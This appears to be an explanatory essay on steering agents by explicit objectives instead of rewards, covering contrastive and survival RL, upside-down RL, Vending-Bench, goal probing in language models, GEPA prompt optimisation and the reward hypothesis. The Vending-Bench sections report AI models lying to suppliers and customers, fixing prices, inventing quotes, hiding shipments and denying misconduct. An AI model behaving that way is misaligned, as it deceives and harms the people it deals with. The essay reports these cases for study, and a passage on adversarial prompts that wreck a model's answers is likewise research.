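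This is good evidence that these tasks don't require a reward from outside. It is weaker evidence against dense rewards, because other researchers had already solved the tasks with them. A person still has to supply the goal state. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) calls this work goal engineering, in contrast to reward engineering.

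Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the system explored so well. When they replaced the two lists φ and ψ with a single network that took in state, action and goal together, the effect disappeared. This suggested that the learned features were the cause.

### The reward nobody wrote

Two of the three researchers returned to the puzzle a year later. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, argue that the system maximises a reward after all, one that its own features define. Their proof assumes that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. Substituting this into the score gives

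φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ]

E stands for the average over possible futures, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The right-hand side has the form of a standard reinforcement learning objective, a discounted sum of rewards. The reward at each step is ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g), which measures how similar the current state is to the goal in the critic's features.

This resemblance changes during training in a way that would explain the exploration. At first all states have nearly the same features, so every state looks like the goal. The critic's loss depends on telling later states apart, and what their features have in common doesn't help with that. Because the lists have a fixed length in this version of the method, training removes the common part to make room for differences. States that the system has visited without finding the goal therefore stop resembling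 it, while unvisited states still resemble it and attract the policy. Once the system reaches the goal, the states on the way there come to resemble it more, and the policy follows the same route again. Bastankhah and colleagues prove the changes before the goal is reached for a simplified case in which the goal's features stay fixed, and they found the changes afterward in experiments.

The researchers also changed the features to test whether the agent's behaviour would change with them. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same features as the goal. The agent visited that patch far more often, and made detours to it even on runs where it later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite features, the agent avoided that room and took other routes, both during and after training. In another test, they moved the agent's starting point close to the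 goal partway through training. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, although there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

The method also works without a neural network. Using a plain table with one list of features per state, it solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and showed the same two phases. When the researchers replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the method needed about 100 times as many samples. Most of its efficiency seems to come from sharing features between states.

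"Implicit" here means that no person wrote this reward function and no part of the program gives the system ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) after each step. The reward comes from rewriting the actor's objective. Many objectives can be rewritten as rewards, so the algebra alone is weak evidence that the system is pursuing one. The experiments with altered features are better evidence, because when they changed the supposed reward but left the real goal in place, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

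"Without rewards" is a fair description of what people have to provide. Liu and colleagues used a success check to measure results, but their contrastive learner never received it. As a claim about the mathematics, the label is wrong, and the researchers more or less concede this. Liu and colleagues note that when the states are discrete, their objective equals the usual one with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues write that they provide no rewards, then define a reward function for reaching the goal a few pages later.

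The implicit reward matters more in practice than this formal one, because it can differ from what the designer asked for. During training, the system heads for whatever its features currently represent as similar to the goal state, which may not be the state the designer supplied. V-JEPA 2-AC similarly minimises a distance between learned features rather than between real objects.

### Deeper networks and longer journeys

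Reinforcement learning usually relies on small networks of two to five layers. Wang and colleagues trained contrastive learners with up to 1,024 layers, still in simulation. Deeper networks of up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long at the goal as four-layer networks in arm tasks, more than 20 times as long in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as long in tasks with a humanoid body. The improvement often came in jumps. With four layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, with 16 it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault a wall in its way.

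The reward-trained algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested stopped improving at about four layers. They suspect that depth helped the contrastive system because of the form of its loss, which trains the critic to pick the right answer from a set rather than to estimate a value. But greater depth brought little benefit when the system learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of gathering its own experience. In a separate test, deep networks that learned only from a shallow network's poor exploration did about as badly as shallow ones.

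Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to predict when the system will arrive. For each future step t, it estimates the probability that the system reaches the goal at that step if it hasn't done so before. From these estimates one can work out the probability that the arrival time T is later than t, and the value of an action is

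Q = − Σₜ γᵗ Pr(T > t)

If γ is close to 1, this is roughly minus the expected number of steps to the goal. It is also exactly the value of an action when each step before arrival earns a reward of −1, which is how the paper introduces it. The system learns it from recorded arrival times and from runs that ended before reaching the goal, which are treated as evidence that arrival takes at least as long as the run lasted.

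Minimising arrival time alone does not require a system to slow down. The humanoid reached its target in 100% of trials with a 32-layer network, but it lunged at full speed, fell over and spent almost no time at the target. The robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube flew past its destination. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues fixed this by counting an arrival only if the system stays at the goal for a set number of consecutive steps. When they required 32 steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and stayed at the target for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps in a trial.

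The survival method did substantially better than the contrastive system in 7 of 12 environments and was competitive in most of the others, with half as many layers. The difference was largest over long distances. In a maze enlarged to four times its normal dimensions, the contrastive system's success rate fell below 30%, while the survival method's stayed above 80%. The survival method did worse on a hard pushing task, because its random exploration rarely made the arm touch the cube. Hindsight relabelling can't help much there, because if the cube never moves, the system can only learn from its records to leave the cube where it is.

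### Asking for a score

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the policy takes a desired return, meaning the total reward over a period of time, as an input. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Training picks two steps from a recorded run and adds up the rewards between them. It then trains the policy to output the action taken at the first step when given that return and that length of time as its command. A single run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million examples. To use the policy, a person asks for a high return. In the pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024), the program subtracts the reward received at each step from the return still to be obtained.

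The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It predicts the next action from a sequence of desired returns, states and past actions. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that conditioning on return has had most of its success with transformers that learn from existing recordings.

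These systems need recorded rewards, but they don't use them as a reward signal. In the greenhouse with a target of 21, leaving the heater off earned −2 and heating earned −1. An upside-down learner learns equally well from both trials that leaving the heater off is the way to obtain −2 and heating is the way to obtain −1. The low score makes leaving the heater off less likely only when someone asks for −1.

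The recorded scores tie the policy to the old reward function. Suppose the owner changes the target to 18 and again asks for a score of −1. The policy heats the greenhouse, because that is how it got −1 before, and the greenhouse ends up 4 degrees too warm. A record relabelled with the temperature it reached, such as "to get from 20 to 22, heat", remains true whatever the owner wants. So hindsight relabelling of states, unlike conditioning on returns, keeps information about the world separate from the choice of target.

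### When a high score was luck

Conditioning on return has a further problem when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, and a risky one returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. If a system tries both actions many times, every return of 10 in its records will have followed the risky action. A policy trained on these records therefore takes the risky action whenever someone asks for 10, and averages 1 instead of the 6 it could have had. More data won't correct this, because only the risky action ever returns 10.

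The risky action does follow the command. If the owner needs exactly 10 and anything less is worthless, it is the right choice, and a contrastive learner with "holding 10" as its goal would choose it too. But people ask for the maximum when they want the best policy, and the two are the same only when chance plays no part. A planner that compared average payoffs would choose the action that pays 6.

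The wording of the command matters. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) trained policies to follow commands that relate the return to a given number, in a simple choice task and a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. In the example above, 1,100 records would satisfy the command "get more than 5". Of these, 1,000 used the safe action, so a policy that imitates them would take the risk only one time in 11 and average about 5.5. The command "get more than 6" would bring back the full failure. The person giving the command therefore has to know roughly what average return is achievable, which is often what they hoped the system would find out.

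In the original paper, Schmidhuber proposes handling chance by training on expected rewards instead of the ones that happened to occur. Each use of the risky action then goes into the records as a 1, and each use of the safe action as a 6. The highest return on record is now 6, and asking for it produces the safe action. But those averages have to be estimated, which means predicting rewards, and the paper's subtitle is "Don't Predict Rewards – Just Map Them to Actions". When chance also affects which state comes next, he suggests dynamic programming, a way of working out long-run averages step by step, and acknowledges that this adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) shows that repeated rounds of training can also fail to settle on a stable policy.

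## Can a language model be steered by a quantity named in its instructions?

People give a large language model its command as text, so they can name almost any quantity, such as a temperature, a bank balance or the number of steps to an exit, whereas an upside-down learner takes two numbers, a return and a length of time. The language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text from the text it is given, and its parameters stay fixed while it does so. If the same model acts to make money in one conversation and to reach an exit in another, the difference must come from the text.

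Suppose a language model runs the greenhouse by writing either "heat" or "off". Its text could include:

- an instruction that names the quantity: "Keep the air as close to 21 °C as possible."
- a reading of the present value: "The air is at 20 °C."
- numerical scores of past attempts: "Off scored −2. Heat scored −1."
- a comment in words: "With the heater off, the air cooled by a degree."

The instruction supplies the objective, while the reading and the comment supply information for making the decision. A model that has the instruction can use the scores to check its predictions, but a model without it has to guess what the scores measure. A score may also make the model write "heat" again, much as a reward would, but this effect ends when the text is no longer in the model's context.

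### A business with $500

Much of the evidence about naming a quantity comes from a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model $500 and charges it a daily fee of $2. The model has to find wholesalers, order by email, wait for deliveries, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the model fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is cash in hand, plus cash in the machine, plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

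The model can check its balance and stock, and each morning it receives a list of what customers bought, but it isn't given the rule that generates the sales. For each product, the simulation starts from a typical price, typical sales and a price sensitivity, then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather, the range of products and chance. If cola sales drop from ten cans to seven after a price rise, the price may be the reason, but so may the weather or the day of the week. The balance shows how much money the model has, and comparing it with yesterday's gives a rough score for recent decisions, but the model can't see from it what a different price would have earned.

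| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Part of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 56% |
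| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

Each model had five runs. The human result comes from one person who worked at the task for five hours with no prior knowledge of it. Seven of the nine models, including the two best, sold fewer than 100 items in at least one run.

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and identified higher sales at weekends. In its shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also misread the rule about failure as ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails announcing that the business was closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the simulation kept charging $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a run exceeded the 30,000 tokens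 (words or parts of words) that the model could process at once.

The breakdown began with false information, but then the model stopped trying to make money at all. A planner can't stop pursuing its objective this way, because its program computes the objective for every sequence of actions it considers. A language model's instruction is only one part of the text it reads, and a long series of messages about a supposed emergency may have more influence on what it writes next.

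### Later models and real shops

Newer models earn far more. The successor test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It counts only the final money balance, so unsold stock is worth nothing. GPT-6 Astra ranks first, with an average of $15,515, on the leaderboard kept by Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

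Results with real money have been worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions included "Your task is to generate profits from it" and a warning that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy. Anthropic described the result as close to success, with some curious failures. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete for real profit. One business, which offers same-day funeral programmes, is listed with two sales and a loss of $503.

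Other groups have built tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews them, notes that final outcomes alone show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. They also show little about the instruction's effect. Vending-Bench mostly compares different models under the same goal. To isolate the effect of naming money as the goal, a test would have to give the same model the same shop and ask it to maximise something else, such as the number of items sold. A model that follows the instruction should then cut its prices, even if that costs it money.

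### Lying to suppliers

A bank balance doesn't show how the money was made. According to a list from Andon Labs quoted in the magazine Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds on its way to a record balance of about $8,017. Some of this happened in the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run vending machines at the same location. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

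TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar conduct by a later model. Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers, joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed dividing up the products or setting minimum prices anyway.

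The next three models didn't collude, but all of them deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | fixed prices, lied to suppliers and customers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented quotes, joined price-fixing schemes, broke truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
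| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | kept goods it had not paid for |

Comparisons between models don't establish that a profit objective makes models cheat because cheating earns more money. In one comparison that fits this explanation, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models and no deception, but also lower earnings. However, GPT-6 Sol made more money without a cartel than Opus 5 did with one, and Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. These models differ in business skill as well as honesty, and each average comes from only five or six runs. A better test would be to run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

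The differences between models do support a narrower conclusion, that the named quantity doesn't determine a model's conduct by itself. The models all pursued money in the same simulated business, and one behaved far better than the others. Conduct also doesn't improve steadily with each release. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to negotiating deceptively, which Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

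All of this took place in simulations, with no real suppliers or customers. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, said of Opus 4.6's results that current models have a good grasp of their situation. If a model treats the task as a game, it may bluff more freely than it would with real suppliers. But a model that mistakes a real situation for a game could do the same things to real people.

### Moving the goal and looking inside

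You can test whether a model follows its goal by moving the goal and seeing whether the model's actions change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model text maps of 300 grids and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes.

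On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest. The share was 100% on open floor and 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not change performance by a statistically significant amount. So the model headed for the goal wherever the goal was on the map, just as the greenhouse planner followed the new target when the owner changed 21 to 18.

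The model could also take a detour to reach its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. But the instruction didn't cancel every other tendency. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect this comes from associations in the training data, since keys usually mean progress in games.

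A model may make a wrong move because it misrepresents the maze rather than because it pursues the goal weakly. To distinguish these causes, the researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers whether a given grid square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe was right about 70–75% of the time. Its best guess for the goal was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and located walls poorly.

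Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the shortest paths on these decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than from pursuing a different goal. The evidence is moderate, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open floor, so even an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

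Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time (chance is 25%) using activations from just after the model had reasoned in writing. It got the first five moves all right 7% of the time (chance is 0.1%) using activations from before the reasoning. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but not much of a decodable plan.

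These results don't show that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves. To test that, the researchers copied activations into the model from runs in which the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the map or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the map is close to giving it a different map, so the experiment doesn't isolate a stored goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores goal information and keeps it stable.

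### Learning from comments instead of parameter updates

A reading or an instruction helps with the task at hand. Comments on past attempts can also help with later tasks if someone turns them into better instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this. Their program improves a prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each problem, while the model's parameters stay fixed. It keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

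1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training problems.
2. Record the model's reasoning, its score and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same problems and discard it unless its score is higher.
5. Score the surviving prompt on a separate set of problems and add it to the pool.

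The program finally returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

For example, one task was to write a search query for the second of two documents needed to answer a question. The original prompt was one line that named the inputs and the output. The improved prompt included instructions not to rephrase the question and to search for the missing information instead. Under these instructions, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

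Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's parameters using a score for each complete attempt. Both started from the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
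| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, probably because it learns more from each failure. If a program doesn't compile, GRPO receives only a score of 0, whatever the mistake was, while GEPA also receives the error message. The prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, although nobody had adapted them to that model.

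The comparison doesn't show that comments can replace reward in general. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, which may depend more on reasoning skill than on advice that fits in a prompt. To save computation, the researchers used GRPO to train only a small set of added parameters, though they report a similar result when they trained all the model's parameters.

GEPA also needs numerical scores to select which rewritten prompts to keep, and it uses most of its attempts for scoring rather than for comments. It keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one problem, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and chooses prompts to rewrite from this varied set. With this rule, GEPA raised the average score across four tasks by 12.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues changed only this rule, so that the program always rewrote the prompt with the highest average score, the gain fell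 to 6.1 points.

They also reversed the metric, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. It found a prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's success on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in a number. Reflecting in words can therefore improve or ruin a system, depending on which prompts score well on the metric. The prompt still contained the correct task, so the result also shows how fragile steering by text can be.

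The contribution of the comments alone is less certain. When GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip, it could revise each one up to ten times using compiler errors and speed measurements. Its programs used on average only 4% of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic. With GEPA the average was 31%, but the comments could include relevant passages from technical manuals, and the selection of prompts also helped. The effect of numerical scores is just as hard to isolate, because the model that rewrites the prompts receives scores and comments together. An experiment that gave the model only scores in some runs and only comments in others would better separate their effects.

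### Most of these models had been rewarded before

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Most of the models in these experiments had already gone through this reward training. The experiments therefore show that a finished model can work towards a new quantity without new rewards, but not that it could have gained this ability without any reward training.

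The confound also makes the misconduct hard to explain. A model may lie to a supplier because the instruction made money the goal, because earlier rewards favoured winning, or because its training text contains many negotiators who bluff. Opus 4.8's better behaviour shows that the misconduct depends partly on the model, but it doesn't show whether reward training is responsible.

Training a system only to predict can give it some of what a goal-directed system needs. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a network only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. It learned this information, which is useful for making decisions, without reward, though predicting a move isn't the same as trying to win.

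The robot controller π₀.₅ learned to follow some written instructions by imitating demonstrations, though it failed at others. So a system can learn to follow a written goal without reward, at least when the demonstrations cover it. Following such instructions is still far from managing a simulated business for a year, which requires a model to keep working towards a number through thousands of decisions.

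A direct test would compare one language model after it had been trained by prediction, then by imitation, and then by reward. At each stage, researchers would have it run the same vending machine and vary the quantity named in the instruction. If the model trained by imitation, but not yet by reward, changed its prices and orders to suit each quantity, reward wouldn't be necessary for this kind of steering. If it chose sensible actions but lost track of the task after a few weeks, while the rewarded version kept going, reward would have helped the model persist rather than taught it which actions suit the quantity.

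Two problems could spoil the test. A model trained only on prediction might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, because documents that contain instructions often continue that way. The researchers would have to present the task as a document that the model could usefully continue, such as the log of a competent shop manager. The examples for the imitation stage would also have to come from people, because answers written by a model trained with rewards could pass on the effects of those rewards.

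### Choosing a goal from what a system already knows

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has proposed deliberately following this order. He would let a system learn about the world by any method that works, then choose its goal from the concepts it has learned, instead of trying to instill the goal through rewards.

Herd discusses three ways to steer an AI system by an explicit objective. The simplest is to tell an agent built on a language model what its goal is. John Wentworth's version applies to a network that has developed its own internal search for ways to reach a goal. Engineers would find where the network represents the goal and substitute a different concept. Steve Byrnes's version applies to an agent with a critic, the part that estimates how good a situation is. Engineers would get the agent to think about the desired concept, confirm this from its activations, and strengthen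 the connections from that concept to the critic so that the critic rates the concept highly.

One of Herd's reasons is that the same examples can fit more than one concept. A being that had only seen acts of kindness might learn charity, with an overtone of condescension, instead of kindness. If it already had the concept of kindness, one could point to that concept directly. He also expects prediction to produce richer concepts than reward does, because each prediction can be wrong in many informative ways, while a reward is a single number. When a reader asked for evidence, he said he knew of no rigorous comparison.

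Herd also argues that his approach removes the worry that training will produce a hidden search process with its own goal. That seems too strong for the version that relies on instructions, since GPT-OSS-20B had a clearly stated goal and still went out of its way for useless keys. Stating a goal influences the model's behaviour but doesn't remove tendencies it has already learned in training.

Herd grants that people could choose the wrong concept, or one that fits familiar situations but fails in new ones, and that a concept can shift if the system keeps learning. He therefore prefers the modest goal of doing what people mean and checking with them over an ambitious one such as human flourishing. The approach also requires developers to stop training when the system has useful concepts but isn't yet dangerous. He thinks this is feasible because learning in large networks has been fairly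 predictable.

One reply to the contrast with reward is that reward training also selects from what a language model has already learned. The model can continue text in the manner of many characters with different aims, and rewarding some of its answers may only make some of these characters more likely. Herd agreed, and suggested that he should perhaps have emphasised that his method selects goals explicitly. He thinks rewards may also select a goal, but a poorly specified one, such as doing whatever people tend to like in the situations that came up in training.

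That concession makes the proposal more modest but also clearer. Unlike training with rewards, it requires somebody to state the goal or identify the concept, so other people can examine the choice. Developers who use rewards know which answers they approved but have to infer what the system learned from them.

Another reader objected that knowing a concept doesn't make a system care about it. A boy may know that hitting his friends is bad because his mother told him so, but he follows the rule only because he cares what she thinks. Herd answered that in his method, engineers would change the connections between the concept and the part of the system that evaluates outcomes, which no parent can do to a child. This answer works for Byrnes's version, in which someone edits the critic, but not for an instruction in a prompt, which changes no connections and depends on the model's earlier training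 for any effect.

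## Is an explicit objective just a reward under another name?

In Byrnes's version of goal selection, engineers edit a critic until it rates a chosen concept highly, and those ratings could naturally be called rewards. Similarly, when the robot arm minimises its distance to the photograph, it maximises a reward equal to minus that distance. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the general claim in 2004 with the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising expected total reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If he is right, the difference between rewards and explicit objectives may be only a matter of wording.

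The hypothesis is about reward functions. It leaves open whether anyone then sends the numbers to a learner as reward signals.

### What a goal must be like for a reward to express it

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, such as "20 degrees, heat, 22 degrees, off". Since chance affects most outcomes, the preferences must also rank lotteries, such as a coin toss between two histories. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. The system may compute the reward from its own observations, or a designer may send it a reward based on what the designer sees.

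The conditions begin with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, of which there are four. The utility function they guarantee ranks lotteries by its average.

Completeness requires you to compare every pair of options. You may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but you can't decline to compare them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. If a care robot is told to respect an old man's independence and to keep him safe, but not how much of one is worth how much of the other, its goal violates this axiom.

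Transitivity requires that if you like apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, then you like apples at least as much as chocolate. A group's goal can violate this, although Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal can. Suppose three people own the greenhouse and decide by majority vote. The first ranks tomatoes above cucumbers above peppers, the second cucumbers above peppers above tomatoes, and the third peppers above tomatoes above cucumbers. Tomatoes then beat cucumbers, cucumbers beat peppers, and peppers beat tomatoes, each by two votes to one.

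Independence requires that your preference between two options not depend on the chances they share. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin toss that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same toss with a banana in place of the apple, however the coin is weighted. Some kinds of caution break this rule. Suppose a goal scores a lottery by its average payoff minus three times its variance. A certain payoff of 1 scores 1, which beats a certain payoff of 0. But a 25% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing scores 0.25 − 3 × 0.1875, or about −0.31, which is worse than a certain 0, so a system with this goal would turn down that lottery even if it were free. Milder caution is compatible with the axiom. For example, a system that maximizes expected utility also avoids many gambles if its utility rises more and more slowly with money.

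Continuity requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as the banana. A greenhouse owner who gives absolute priority to preventing fire breaks this axiom. She prefers a good harvest to a poor one and a poor one to a fire, but she would choose a certain poor harvest over a good one that came with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of fire. Few people who claim this priority act on it, since any heater carries some risk of fire.

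Engineers often want to limit an average, but such a limit can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the owner wants the largest harvest possible while using at most 10 litres of water a day on average.

| Plan | Harvest | Water per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 kg | 10 litres |
| B | 12 kg | 14 litres |
| C | 4 kg | 2 litres |

She prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. A coin toss between A and C averages 6 kg and 6 litres, while a toss between B and C averages 8 kg and 8 litres. Both averages are within the limit, so she prefers the toss with B, even though she prefers A to B. Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks A above C and C above B, but adding even a tiny chance of B to A pushes the average over 10 litres and makes the mixture worse than C, so no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as C.

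### The trivial reward and the useful one

For a goal that satisfies the four axioms, a reward is easy to construct. If h is the history so far, t the next step and u the utility function, let

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The reward for each step is the amount that step adds to the utility. When we sum these rewards over a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the final utility minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is constant, so maximising total reward is the same as maximising utility.

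Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial. The reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, and a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. For that, the preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The strength of the preference between them may then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and no others, have a utility of the form

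u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

For example, if u(A) = 10, u(B) = 6, r(t) = −1 and γ(t) = 0.9, then putting t first gives utilities of 8 for A and 4.4 for B. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6, but A is still better. If γ is 1, the gap stays the same, so it doesn't matter whether an extra step delays the good history or the bad one.

The fifth axiom excludes goals in which an earlier step changes what is good later. Suppose a system first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Under the earlier penalty of three times the variance, its best policy is to choose whichever amount it didn't receive first. The total is then always 1, which scores 1, whereas always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, which scores 0.75. A reward that depends only on the second amount can't favour 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Bowling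 and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by making the reward depend on the first amount as well. This produces the right choice here, but the variance penalty still violates independence, as the refused lottery ticket shows.

### Water exactly one bed

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the same problem from the side of a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a Markov reward. They consider three notions of a task:

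- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must do better than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, for instance "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty"

For each notion, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position. North, south, east and west are all acceptable, but the robot has to stick to one.

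A smaller case of the same type shows why. A robot passes two beds in turn and should water exactly one of them, no matter which. Watering the first bed earns x, watering the second earns y, and leaving a bed dry earns nothing. Watering only the second bed must earn more than watering neither, so y > 0. Watering only the first must earn more than watering both, so x > x + y, which requires y < 0. No value of y satisfies both conditions.

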